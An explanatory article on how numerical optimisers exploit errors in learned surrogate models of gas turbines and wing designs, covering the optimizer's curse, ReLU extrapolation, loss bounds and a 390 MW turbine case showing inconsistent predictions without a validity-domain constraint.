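# How optimisers exploit errors in learned plant models, and how constraints guard against it

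## The plant, the learned model and the optimiser

Engineers who run power stations, refineries and chemical plants look for operating settings, such as a fuel flow or a temperature, that lower cost or fuel use while keeping the equipment within its limits. One way to find them is to fit a function to the plant's operating data, so that it predicts an output such as efficiency from the settings and conditions, and then use a numerical optimiser to search that function for better settings. The fitted function is a learned model, also called a surrogate because it stands in for the plant or for a detailed simulation of it. The settings the optimiser returns are its recommendation. The search tends to end where the learned model's predictions are too favourable, so the recommended settings can be impossible or unsafe.

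The running example is a gas turbine with a capacity of 395 megawatts (MW), which Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues (2025) study in *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning*. A compressor supplies air, heaters warm the natural gas, and the two burn in a combustion chamber. The hot gases expand through the turbine and drive the rotor of a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then goes to a heat recovery steam generator, which makes steam to produce more power.

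Two figures describe how well the machine uses its fuel. Thermal efficiency is the share of the gas's chemical energy that comes out as electricity. Turbine heat rate is the heat, in kilojoules, needed to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity, so lower is better. Since a kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, efficiency is 3,600 divided by the heat rate. The lowest heat rate in the turbine's records, 8,377 kJ/kWh, therefore corresponds to the highest efficiency, 42.97%.

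### Controllers, optimiser and protection

A feedback controller continually compares a measurement with a set point, the target value it has to hold, and moves a valve or a vane to close the gap. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, treats this loop as the basic building block of any control system. *Dynamic Modelling of Combined Cycle Power Plant for Load Frequency Control* (2021) identifies two major points of control in a gas turbine, the air flow at the compressor inlet and the fuel flow at the fuel valve. Three loops act on the fuel. One governs speed, another holds the exhaust temperature at a reference value so that the turbine does not overheat, and a third limits acceleration. In the standard turbine model that *Improvement of Identification Procedure Using Hybrid Cuckoo Search Algorithm* (2019) describes, a selector passes only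 the lowest of the three signals to the valve, so any loop can cut the fuel but cannot raise it above what the other two allow.

The optimiser chooses the set points for the controllers below it. The best operating point shifts with prices, disturbances and the available equipment, so the optimiser must recalculate it regularly. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* defines this recalculation as real-time optimisation. Some plants send the new set points straight to the controllers, while in others an operator decides whether to enter them. In both cases, the set points are useful only if the controllers can hold them.

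The protection system is separate from both. It compares a few measurements with fixed limits and trips the plant (shuts it down) when one crosses its limit. For turbine speed, the trip point is typically 112% of the rated value, according to Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection*, a manufacturer's data sheet for a device that works independently of the speed governor. Turbomachinery International's *Overspeed protection system design verification and testing* recommends designing the control and emergency systems together while keeping key elements of them independent. Early industrial gas turbines already had independent devices to protect against overspeed, overtemperature, fire and loss of flame, according to *Speedtronic Mark V Gas Turbine Control System*.

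Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure people or wreck equipment. Electrical Review's *Guidelines for gas turbines* (2003) lists several sources of such danger in a gas turbine, including pressurised fuel (often inside an enclosure), high-speed rotating parts and electrical hazards. But the term means something different at each layer. The protection system is safety-critical in the strictest sense because it is often the last automatic barrier. A controller fault can quickly drive the machine towards overspeed or overheating, and the protection system must then intervene. The optimiser does not directly control the fuel valve, and most of its bad recommendations will only waste fuel or cause an unwanted trip. They become dangerous where no trip covers the hazard, for instance when a combination of values slowly damages the machine although each value is within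 its own limit.

### Fitting and scoring the model

Engineers would have little reason to learn a model if they had exact equations for the plant and a solver could handle them. In their October tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, Fang and Serra (2026) give two situations in which learning is well justified. Either no formula links the settings to the outcome but data exist, or a formula exists but the solver cannot easily work with it, so the engineer uses it to generate data. Slow simulators raise a similar problem, because an optimiser may need thousands of evaluations. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, cite physics-based engine codes that can take hours to simulate a short drive, even on powerful computers. The turbine belongs mostly to the missing-formula case. Its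 thermodynamics are textbook material, but no textbook gives the exact response of a particular machine in its current state of wear, and the plant logs operating data anyway.

The learned model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear activation function. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the data. A large enough network can approximate most functions to any desired accuracy, but Fang and Serra point out that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and that training algorithms come with much weaker guarantees. They advise trying a linear regression first.

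To judge the fit, engineers hold some of the data back. Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*, divide their records at random: 70% for training, 15% for validation, which guides choices such as network size, and 15% for a test that they run once, after fixing every choice. Two scores summarise the result. For $N$ observations with measured outputs $y_i$, predictions $\hat y_i$ and mean output $\bar y$, the root mean square error (RMSE) and the coefficient of determination ($R^2$) are

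$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{i}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

RMSE has the units of the output and gives large errors extra weight. $R^2$ compares the squared error with the spread of the data, so a perfect fit scores 1 and always predicting the mean scores 0. Ashraf and colleagues report test RMSEs for the 395 MW turbine of 1.16 MW for power, 0.40 percentage points for efficiency and 99 kJ/kWh for heat rate, with $R^2$ values of 1.0, 0.96 and 0.97. The heat rate has a standard deviation of 579 kJ/kWh, so its RMSE corresponds to an $R^2$ of $1-(99/579)^2$, or about 0.97.

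These scores are good, but they are averages. An RMSE of 100 kJ/kWh could mean an error of 100 at every point, or an error of 1,000 at one point in a hundred and almost none elsewhere. Ansar and colleagues start from the fact that scores over a whole data set do not locate a model's errors. With a random split, the test points also come from the same operating history as the training points. The scores therefore describe accuracy in conditions like those in which the plant has already run, and an optimiser may search outside them.

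### Which inputs can anyone change?

Ashraf and colleagues predict the turbine's power, efficiency and heat rate from nine inputs. The ranges below come from their data, but the last column is based on how this kind of turbine works.

| Input | Range in the data | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas fuel flow rate | 29–50 lb/s | Fuel valve |
| Fuel gas temperature at the combustion chamber | 484–535 °F | Fuel heating |
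| Performance heater gas outlet temperature | 400–425 °F | Fuel heating |
| Compressor discharge pressure | 186–312 psi | Response to air flow, fuel flow and weather |
| Compressor discharge temperature | 813–926 °F | Response to air flow, fuel flow and weather |
| Flue gas temperature at the steam generator inlet | 629–673 °C | Response to combustion and expansion |
| Ambient temperature | 20–34 °C | Weather |
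| Ambient pressure | 983–992 hPa | Weather |
| Ambient humidity | 34–98% | Weather |

Only the fuel flow is clearly a setting, and even that usually follows from the power the operator has asked for, since the controllers move the valve. Whether the two fuel-heating temperatures can be adjusted depends on the plant. The compressor's discharge pressure and temperature are responses to the air flow, the fuel flow and the weather.

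A fitted function contains none of this and returns a prediction for any nine numbers. Let $u$ be the settings, $r$ the responding variables and $w$ the ambient conditions. On the real machine, $r$ depends on $u$ and $w$, so the plant can reach only triples $(u,r,w)$ that satisfy this dependence. If a model takes $x=(u,r,w)$ as one list of inputs, the optimiser can choose all three independently unless someone adds a constraint.

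The engineer chooses the decision variables, which are the inputs that the optimiser may change. Ashraf and colleagues put all nine inputs into $x$ and set tight bounds on the three ambient ones, near their means, to imitate steady weather. The other six can vary. Fang and Serra fix outside conditions directly, as exogenous parameters, before solving. In their worked example, a firm divides an advertising budget among eight channels, and the exogenous parameters are the product's price, last month's sales and a competitor's budget. Ambient conditions can be fixed in the same way, but the example doesn't show how to treat compressor pressure, because it has no variables that respond to the decisions.

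### The optimisation problem

In general form, the optimiser solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{x}\quad & \hat f(x)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \hat g_j(x)\le 0,\quad j=1,\dots,m\\ & h_k(x)\le 0,\quad k=1,\dots,p\\ & x^L\le x\le x^U.\end{aligned}$$

The list of decision variables is $x$, with any fixed conditions already filled in. A hat marks whatever comes from data, so $\hat f$ is the predicted quantity to minimise, for example heat rate, and each $\hat g_j$ is a learned constraint, such as a predicted emission minus its permitted value. Each $h_k$ is a known constraint that an engineer can write down without data, such as a mass balance (an equality counts as two inequalities). The vectors $x^L$ and $x^U$ hold the lower and upper limits for each variable, called box bounds. Box bounds do not account for how variables move together, so they permit the lowest fuel flow in the records alongside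 the highest compressor pressure.

For the turbine, meeting the grid's power demand takes priority over efficiency, because the plant sells that power. Ashraf and colleagues therefore minimise predicted heat rate minus predicted efficiency, both scaled from 0 to 1, and require the squared gap between predicted power and its set point to stay below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Like the objective, this requirement depends on a learned model. In the notation above, it is the constraint $\hat g(x)=(\hat P(x)-P_{\text{set}})^2-\varepsilon\le 0$, where $\hat P$ is the power model.

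The optimisation problem can grow quickly. Yang and colleagues minimise an engine's nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide emissions over a 25-minute drive, using a network that predicts emissions and torque from fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio. The torque must meet a prescribed value in each of 1,500 one-second steps. Each step has its own copy of the network, so the problem has 7,501 continuous variables, not counting the network's internal ones.

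### Putting the network inside a solver

Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Optimisation holds the weights fixed and changes the inputs, so the solver needs the trained network as a set of equations. With a smooth activation function this is direct. Ansar and colleagues use one hidden layer and write the whole model as

$$\hat y=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(v)=\frac{v}{1+e^{-v}},$$

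where the $W$ and $b$ terms are the trained weights and constants and SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit, acts on each hidden unit separately. The expression has a slope everywhere, and a nonlinear solver such as IPOPT can take it as it stands.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a kink instead. It outputs $a=\max\{0,v\}$, where $v$ is the unit's weighted sum plus its constant. Fang and Serra show how to express it exactly with linear constraints and one binary variable $z$:

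$$v=a-\bar a,\qquad 0\le a\le Mz,\qquad 0\le\bar a\le\bar M(1-z),\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $z=1$, the last inequality forces $\bar a$ to zero and the unit outputs $a=v$. If $z=0$, then $a$ is zero and $\bar a$ absorbs the negative value of $v$. For example, a weighted sum of $-3$ gives $z=0$, $a=0$ and $\bar a=3$. The constants $M$ and $\bar M$ must be large enough to cover the range of $v$ in both directions, or the constraints will rule out legitimate inputs. Constants that are too large also cause trouble, because the solver temporarily lets $z$ take fractional values while searching. With $M=1000$, a unit can then output 1 at $z=0.001$, so the value of $z$ is almost no guide to whether the unit should be on or off.

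Hardly anyone needs to write these constraints by hand. Fang and Serra list packages that generate them, including OMLT, Gurobi Machine Learning, PySCIPOpt-ML and MathOptAI.jl. In their OMLT slides, *Optimal decision-making with trained NN embedded*, Zhang, Campos and colleagues (2024) pair the binary-variable form of ReLU with mixed-integer linear solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX or CBC, and smooth networks with nonlinear solvers such as IPOPT or SNOPT.

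IPOPT and SNOPT are local solvers, which start from an initial guess, use the slopes of the functions to find better points nearby, and stop when no small change improves the result. If the predicted surface has several local minima, the starting point determines which one they reach. Ashraf and colleagues found that the turbine's surface has several minima and started SNOPT from several points. *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* (2025) likewise uses different initial guesses for a gas power plant at 950 and 1,090 MW. Repeated starts make a good minimum more likely but don't prove that it is the lowest.

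A global solver provides that proof, up to a stated tolerance. Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound. They split the problem by fixing binary variables, compute the best value each branch could contain, and discard any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. In the worst case, a network with $N$ ReLU units produces $2^N$ branches. Yang and colleagues could prove optimality for small problems but accepted local solutions for much larger networks. Fang and Serra recommend small ReLU networks with many weights set to zero, and consider SiLU less appealing for this purpose. In the same month, Ansar and colleagues chose SiLU and a local solver. Their networks have at most 32 hidden units, so a ReLU version would need at most 32 binary variables for each predicted output, and proving global optimality should be feasible.

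Such a proof covers $\hat f$ and the constraints as the engineer wrote them. If $\hat f$ is wrong at the point the solver returns, the turbine will not deliver the predicted efficiency, even though the proof is valid.

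## Why an optimiser finds the errors of a learned model

The optimality error is the gap between predicted and true performance at the point an optimiser recommends. Model exploitation occurs when the optimiser chooses that point because the model overestimates performance there. This can happen through selection, which picks out favourable errors even when the errors average to zero, or through extrapolation, which moves the search to regions where the errors are large and need not average to zero.

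### Selection among imperfect predictions

Suppose an engineer compares $N$ candidate settings that would all give the turbine exactly the same efficiency. The model's predictions differ from the truth by independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any candidate picked in advance, the expected error is zero. But the engineer picks the highest prediction, and since the true efficiencies are equal, it belongs to the candidate with the largest upward error. The expected size of that error is

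$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The power $N-1$ appears because all the other errors must fall below the winner's.

| Candidates compared | Expected overestimate of the winner | With $\sigma$ = 0.40 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
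| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 1.30 |

The last column uses the test RMSE for the turbine's efficiency as $\sigma$. After comparing 1,000 equally good settings, the engineer would expect a gain of 1.3 percentage points, but the actual gain would be zero.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It requires neither normal errors nor equal candidates. Let $\mu_j$ be the true efficiency of candidate $j$ and $v_j$ its prediction, and assume that each prediction is right on average. Let $j^*$ be the candidate that is truly best and $\hat\jmath$ the one with the highest prediction. By definition $v_{\hat\jmath}\ge v_{j^*}$, so averaging over the errors gives

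$$E[v_{\hat\jmath}]\;\ge\;E[v_{j^*}]=\mu_{j^*}\;\ge\;E[\mu_{\hat\jmath}].$$

On average, the winner's predicted efficiency is therefore at least as high as its true efficiency. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) proves a more general version and shows that the prediction is strictly higher on average whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong candidate.

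The expected overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates whose true values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, with $\sigma=1$. The expected overestimate is 0.54 at $\Delta=1$, 0.21 at $\Delta=2$ and 0.07 at $\Delta=3$, while the chance of picking the best candidate rises from 73% to 92% and then 98%. These figures are from their 2007 correction. An error in the original simulation had made the effect look smaller (0.22 at $\Delta=1$ in the 2006 paper) and fade faster.

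Plants are often at the unfavourable end of that scale because a machine's efficiency curve is usually flat near its best operating point. Many settings there are almost equally good, so the model's errors decide which one ranks first. The flatness also limits the damage, because choosing the wrong setting loses little real efficiency even though the predicted efficiency is too high.

Errors are more serious in learned constraints. The optimiser will raise a predicted emission to its limit if emitting more saves fuel. If the prediction is as likely to be too low as too high at that point, the plant will break the limit half the time. Selection makes violations more frequent, because points where the model underestimates the emission look permissible and remain candidates. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, likewise warn that a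 solution based on a single misspecified model can be infeasible.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated how much of the disappointment in real decisions comes from selection, using 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, and the final payments were $2.77 billion higher. They attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to bids that were systematically too low, with the rest unexplained. The intervals are wide (49–82% for selection and 0–45% for systematic bias) because the estimate of systematic bias relies on only 131 contracts that attracted a single bid.

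Engineers face the same difficulty when they check a learned model against the plant. If they measure only at recommended settings, they will find the predictions too optimistic and may conclude that the model is too optimistic everywhere. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the selected cases attributed all of it to systematic bias. An engineer who then subtracts a constant from every prediction will make the model less accurate at other settings, and the optimiser will still recommend the same ones as before.

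### Neighbouring predictions share their errors

A solver may evaluate thousands of points, but it has fewer independent chances than that to find an optimistic error, because one set of weights produces all the predictions. If the model is too optimistic at one fuel flow, it will probably be too optimistic at a slightly higher one.

To see how much this matters, suppose that every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. Each error can then be written as

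$$e_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i,$$

where $c$ is common to all candidates, the $u_i$ are independent, and all of them have standard deviation $\sigma$. The common part moves every prediction up or down together. It cannot affect which candidate wins, and its mean is zero. Only the individual parts contribute, so the expected overestimate shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.9$, the best of 1,000 candidates carries an expected overestimate of $0.316\times 3.24\sigma$, or 1.02σ, which is about what four independent candidates would give.

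In a fitted model, the correlation between errors falls with distance, so the effective $N$ depends on how many separate neighbourhoods the search can reach. As a rough guide, suppose that errors become independent once a variable moves by a third of its range. One variable then gives about 3 independent candidates, two give 9, and the six free inputs in the turbine problem give $3^6=729$. This is why selection rarely does much harm when an optimiser adjusts one or two set points, but can when it adjusts many.

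### Correcting the prediction

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. Before looking at the predictions, the engineer has some idea of how good such settings usually are, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If both the true values and the errors are normal, the best estimate for a candidate with prediction $v$ is

$$\frac{s^2 v+\sigma^2 m}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The formula moves each prediction towards $m$, and moves it further when the model is noisier. If the true efficiencies vary as much as the errors do ($s=\sigma$), it halves the distance. If the candidates are all equal ($s=0$), it correctly gives $m$ for every candidate, whatever the predictions. Choosing the candidate with the highest corrected value removes the expected disappointment, provided that $m$, $s$ and $\sigma$ are right. Engineers can estimate $m$ and $s$ from the whole group of candidates, which is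 called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler use this approach, as does a similar 2007 paper whose co-author compares the two papers in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, however, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the engineer gets a less biased forecast but the same settings. The recommendation changes only when some predictions are less certain than others, because the formula pulls those back further. Using the correction this way on a plant model requires knowing how the model's error grows away from the data, which a single trained network does not provide.

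Later work estimates the bias in other ways. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) approximates it with a formula and subtracts it, which avoids solving the optimisation problem repeatedly on different parts of the data. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, compares several corrections and concludes that the right one depends on the size of the effects and on the decision maker's aim. An engineer, for example, might need an accurate forecast of fuel savings or only the best settings.

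More data of the same kind makes the errors smaller but does not remove the optimistic bias in the optimiser's result. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that when an optimiser works directly on a sample, the probability of an over-optimistic result does not vanish as the sample grows. However, the gap between the predicted and actual results can still become small enough not to matter.

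### Searches end where data are thin

We have assumed so far that the model's errors are equally large everywhere and zero on average. An optimiser soon leaves the region where that assumption is reasonable, because optima tend to lie at the edge of what the constraints permit. A linear objective over a box always has an optimum at a corner. If an objective keeps improving as one variable moves in a given direction, the optimiser will move that variable to its bound.

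Operating data are sparse at these edges, and correlation between the inputs makes them sparser. In a turbine, fuel flow and compressor discharge pressure rise together, so the records form a narrow diagonal band. If the band is an ellipse that just touches the sides of the box, it fills a fraction $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the area, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables. At $\rho=0.95$ this is 25%. For six variables that form three such pairs, the ellipsoid fills about 0.25% of the box. The box bounds also permit the other 99.75%, where the plant has never run and perhaps cannot.

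Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, consider design problems whose valid inputs form a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space. Almost every direction leads off the sheet, so once the model overestimates anything nearby, the search follows the overestimate to designs that score badly or cannot exist. In process engineering, Misener and Biegler likewise write in *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization* that optimisation is likely to lead to extrapolation if a surrogate replaces the detailed model over the whole space. The solver may then fail to converge, or may stop at a point that is not the detailed model's optimum. If one surrogate represents the entire plant, its answer will probably also violate conservation of mass or energy.

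### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A network's predictions beyond its data depend largely on its activation function. If the input to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units moves along a straight line, each unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, every unit either stays at zero or rises at a constant rate, so the output, a weighted sum of the units, follows a straight line.

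This argument shows that the prediction eventually becomes a straight line, and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this happens soon. The paper analyses a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent on squared error. Along any direction $v$ from the origin, the slope approaches a constant $\beta_v$, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance travelled. Because the theorem makes idealised assumptions about width and training, the paper also reports experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths. A straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in every case.

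As a made-up example, suppose the true heat rate depends on one setting $x$ as $8400+100(x-3)^2$ kJ/kWh, so that the best setting is $x=3$. The plant has only run between 0 and 2, and the network fits the curve perfectly there. At $x=2$ the heat rate is 8,500 and falls by 200 per unit of $x$, and the network continues that slope beyond the data. If the upper bound is 5, the optimiser chooses $x=5$, because the model predicts its lowest heat rate there, $8500-3\times200=7900$. The true heat rate at $x=5$ is 8,800, which is worse than at the edge of the data. The records between 0 and 2 could not have shown that the curve turns up again.

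Other activation functions change the shape of the error but don't remove it. The SiLU function that Ansar and colleagues use approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line for large positive ones, so it behaves like ReLU far from the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested the similar GELU function and found that the trained network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens on one side. Networks with tanh units level off instead, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments they extrapolated well only when the true function was itself a tanh.

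A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction, as Xu and colleagues prove for an idealised network. The extrapolation error was much larger when they held one input constant in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign. Plant records often have these gaps because controllers hold some variables constant and move others together. If the training data contain only one fuel temperature, they provide no evidence about the effect of changing it, but the network still gives the optimiser a slope to follow.

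### What happened when optimisers searched a wing model

The most detailed recent test, *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), tests optimisers on designing aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. Each wing has 38 variables. A learned model scores a wing in about a second, while a detailed simulation of the airflow takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. Each variable must stay within 3.5 standard deviations of its mean. The box formed by these limits contains 93% of the wings in the original data set, but most of its volume is far from any wing in that set.

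In one series of runs, an evolutionary search used 4,096 predictions to find wings with high predicted scores, then sent the 32 best to the simulator. The simulator returned valid results for none of these wings at low lift, 26% at medium lift and 37% at high lift. For the others, it rejected the shape, crashed or ran out of time. The learned model had trained only on simulations that finished, so its scores did not reflect the risk of failure.

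These percentages depend on the simulation procedure as much as on the wings. Before simulating the air, the software has to fill the space around the wing with a mesh of small cells. When Yang, Xia and colleagues tried a different mesh setting on 1,913 shapes that had failed meshing, 605 passed. A failed simulation therefore doesn't prove that a wing is impossible. But the standard settings worked for 999 of 1,000 wings from the original data that had previously been simulated successfully, so meshing failures are concentrated in the unusual shapes that the search favoured.

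In individual searches, the optimality error grows as the predicted ratio rises. In one run, an AI agent allowed to write its own search code first proposed a wing with a predicted ratio of 32.76 and a simulated ratio of 32.06. The next wing was predicted to reach 35.70 and reached 33.15 in simulation, so the predicted gain was 2.94 and the simulated gain was 1.09. In a run at low lift, the prediction rose from 18.30 to 19.08 between two wings while the simulated value fell from 16.04 to 15.74.

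The same kind of computation produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker shifts slightly, in the direction that changes the output most, to make a classifier fail. An optimiser shifts inputs in the same way without an attacker, and can move them much further from the data. Trabucco and colleagues borrow a defence against adversarial examples by training their model to give low scores to the inputs that the optimiser's search finds.

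### A bound on the loss

How much can a wrong model cost? Let $f$ be the true quantity to minimise, such as heat rate, and $\hat f$ the learned model. Let $X$ be the set of settings that the plant can really run at, and $D$ the part of it that the engineer lets the optimiser search. Write $\varepsilon(D)$ for the model's largest error on $D$, so that $|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon(D)$ for every $x$ in $D$. Three points matter: the recommendation $\hat x$, which minimises $\hat f$ over $D$; the point $x_D$ that is truly best within $D$; and the point $x^*$ that is truly best in all of $X$. Then

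$$f(\hat x)\;\le\;\hat f(\hat x)+\varepsilon(D)\;\le\;\hat f(x_D)+\varepsilon(D)\;\le\;f(x_D)+2\varepsilon(D).$$

The outer steps use the error limit, once at $\hat x$ and once at $x_D$. The middle step holds because $\hat x$ has the lowest prediction in $D$. Subtracting $f(x^*)$ gives

$$f(\hat x)-f(x^*)\;\le\;2\varepsilon(D)+\big[f(x_D)-f(x^*)\big].$$

The left side is what the plant loses by following the recommendation instead of running at its true optimum. The bracket is the part of that loss that comes from excluding points outside $D$. If a local solver stops short of the lowest prediction in $D$, the right side grows by the shortfall. The bound covers only the objective. If a learned constraint has an error of up to $\delta$ on $D$, a recommendation that satisfies it can violate the real constraint by as much as $\delta$.

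In the heat-rate example, the model's error beyond $x=2$ is $100(x-2)^2$. The table shows what happens as the engineer raises the highest permitted setting. All losses are in kJ/kWh.

| Highest permitted $x$ | $\varepsilon(D)$ | Lost by exclusion | Bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
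| 5 | 900 | 0 | 1,800 | 400 |

The bound is pessimistic because it has to cover the worst arrangement of errors. At $x=3$ the actual loss is zero because the limit happens to coincide with the true optimum. But the bound correctly shows that extending $D$ a little beyond the data helps at first, and then the growing error outweighs any further gain.

Every remedy acts on one or both terms. Process equations remove settings that the plant cannot reach, and if the equations are right, no reachable setting is lost. Keeping the search near the data reduces $\varepsilon(D)$ but excludes any better setting further away. A penalty on doubtful points makes the same trade-off gradually. An operator who moves in small steps and measures after each one can keep $D$ small and shift it towards better settings, but this takes time and requires trials on a running plant. New data from unexplored conditions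 can reduce $\varepsilon(D)$ without shrinking $D$, but collecting them requires running the plant under those conditions.

### Why a good test score does not protect

The test RMSE is not a substitute for $\varepsilon(D)$, because an average can hide a very large error. On a test set of $n$ records with RMSE $r$, a single record could have an error as large as $r\sqrt n$ if all the others were exact. For the turbine's heat rate, with an RMSE of 99 kJ/kWh and a hypothetical 1,000 test records, that is about 3,130 kJ/kWh. If the test records lie inside $D$, their RMSE is a lower bound on the worst error, $\varepsilon(D)$, but it gives no upper bound.

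Reporting the largest test error as well as the average would help, but only for conditions in which the plant has already run. In other conditions, the model could be wrong by any amount without changing either figure.

Yang, Xia and colleagues measured how far a classifier's score can fall when an optimiser chooses the test points. They trained three standard classifiers on the original wing data to predict which designs would fail in simulation. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. In ordinary cross-validation the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71, which is modest but better than chance. When trained on the central 85% of the designs and tested on the most extreme 15%, they scored 0.52 to 0.63. On 3,840 designs that optimisers had proposed, the scores ranged from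 0.41 to 0.75 depending on the lift and the classifier, and at low lift none was above 0.52.

### When the effect is small

Model exploitation is not inevitable. With few decision variables, the search compares few independent candidates, and the data can cover the space. If each variable has ten levels, two variables give 100 combinations and six give a million. A year of hourly records has 8,760 entries, which could cover the 100 combinations many times over but not the million.

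Small moves also help, because they let errors cancel. Suppose the plant now runs at $x_0$ and the optimiser recommends $\hat x$. The error in the predicted improvement is the difference between the model's errors at the two points. A model that is 100 kJ/kWh too low everywhere still predicts every improvement correctly. If the model's error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the predicted improvement is wrong by at most $L$ times the length of the move.

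The size of the predicted improvement also matters. If both points lie in $D$, the true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus $2\varepsilon(D)$. With an error limit $\varepsilon(D)$ of 100 kJ/kWh, a predicted gain of 500 kJ/kWh means a true gain of at least 300, while a predicted gain of 150 could be a loss of 50.

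## How to recognise a recommendation the plant cannot follow

A good test score is weak evidence that the model is accurate at the one point an optimiser returns, so the engineer has to examine that point directly. Ashraf and colleagues provide a useful example because they solved the same turbine problem twice from the same initial guesses, once with an extra constraint and once without it.

### A gas turbine at 390 MW

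Both runs had to deliver 390 MW, just below the machine's capacity, in nearly constant weather. They used the same networks for power, efficiency and heat rate, with test $R^2$ values of 0.96 or higher. One run had only box bounds, while the other also had to stay inside a validity domain, the region near the training data in which the engineer accepts the model's predictions. For the turbine, this was an ellipsoid around the average of the plant's records. The solver reported a feasible solution for both runs.

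| | Box bounds only | With validity domain | Range in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas fuel flow (lb/s) | 28.56 | 47.4 | 28.56–49.83 |
| Predicted efficiency | 47.80% | 43.02% | 32.44–43.05% |
| Predicted heat rate (kJ/kWh) | 6,793 | 8,447 | 8,363–11,099 |
| Efficiency implied by heat rate | 53.0% | 42.6% | 32.44–43.05% |
| Efficiency implied by fuel and power | about 70% | about 42% | – |

Ansar and colleagues report these ranges for the same turbine. They differ slightly from the ranges in Ashraf and colleagues, where the highest efficiency is 42.97%. The last two rows, which do not appear in the turbine study, were calculated from the published figures to check whether the predictions are consistent with each other.

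In the records, efficiency equals 3,600 divided by the heat rate, since the lowest and highest heat rates give exactly the highest and lowest recorded efficiencies. In the solution with the validity domain, the predicted heat rate implies an efficiency of 42.6%, while the efficiency network predicts 43.02%. The typical test errors of the two networks would together produce a gap of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.4 is unremarkable. With box bounds only, the gap is 5.2 points, so at least one of the two networks must be wrong by 2.6 points or more.

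The fuel flow gives a more severe result. Dividing power by efficiency gives the rate at which the fuel supplies energy. The average recorded output of 296.4 MW at 38.96% efficiency requires 761 MW of fuel energy from 39.20 lb/s of gas, or 19.4 MW per lb/s. At that rate, a flow of 28.56 lb/s supplies about 554 MW, and the turbine would have to convert 70% of it to produce 390 MW. Averages are a rough basis for this calculation, but the lowest recorded values give 68% and the highest 74%. At the network's predicted efficiency of 47.80%, this much fuel would produce only about 265 MW.

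The box-bounds solution therefore has three different efficiencies for one operating point: 47.8%, 53.0% and 70%. This is possible because the three networks were trained separately and no constraint requires their outputs to be consistent.

The fuel flow is probably low because of how the power network uses its inputs. Ashraf and colleagues estimated each input's contribution to the predictions and found that compressor discharge pressure and temperature matter most for power. Fuel and pressure rise together in the records, so the data barely distinguish their effects, and a network can base its power predictions mostly on pressure. The solver can then cut the fuel to improve the predicted efficiency and use a high pressure to keep the predicted power up.

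### Negative emissions and an impossible wine

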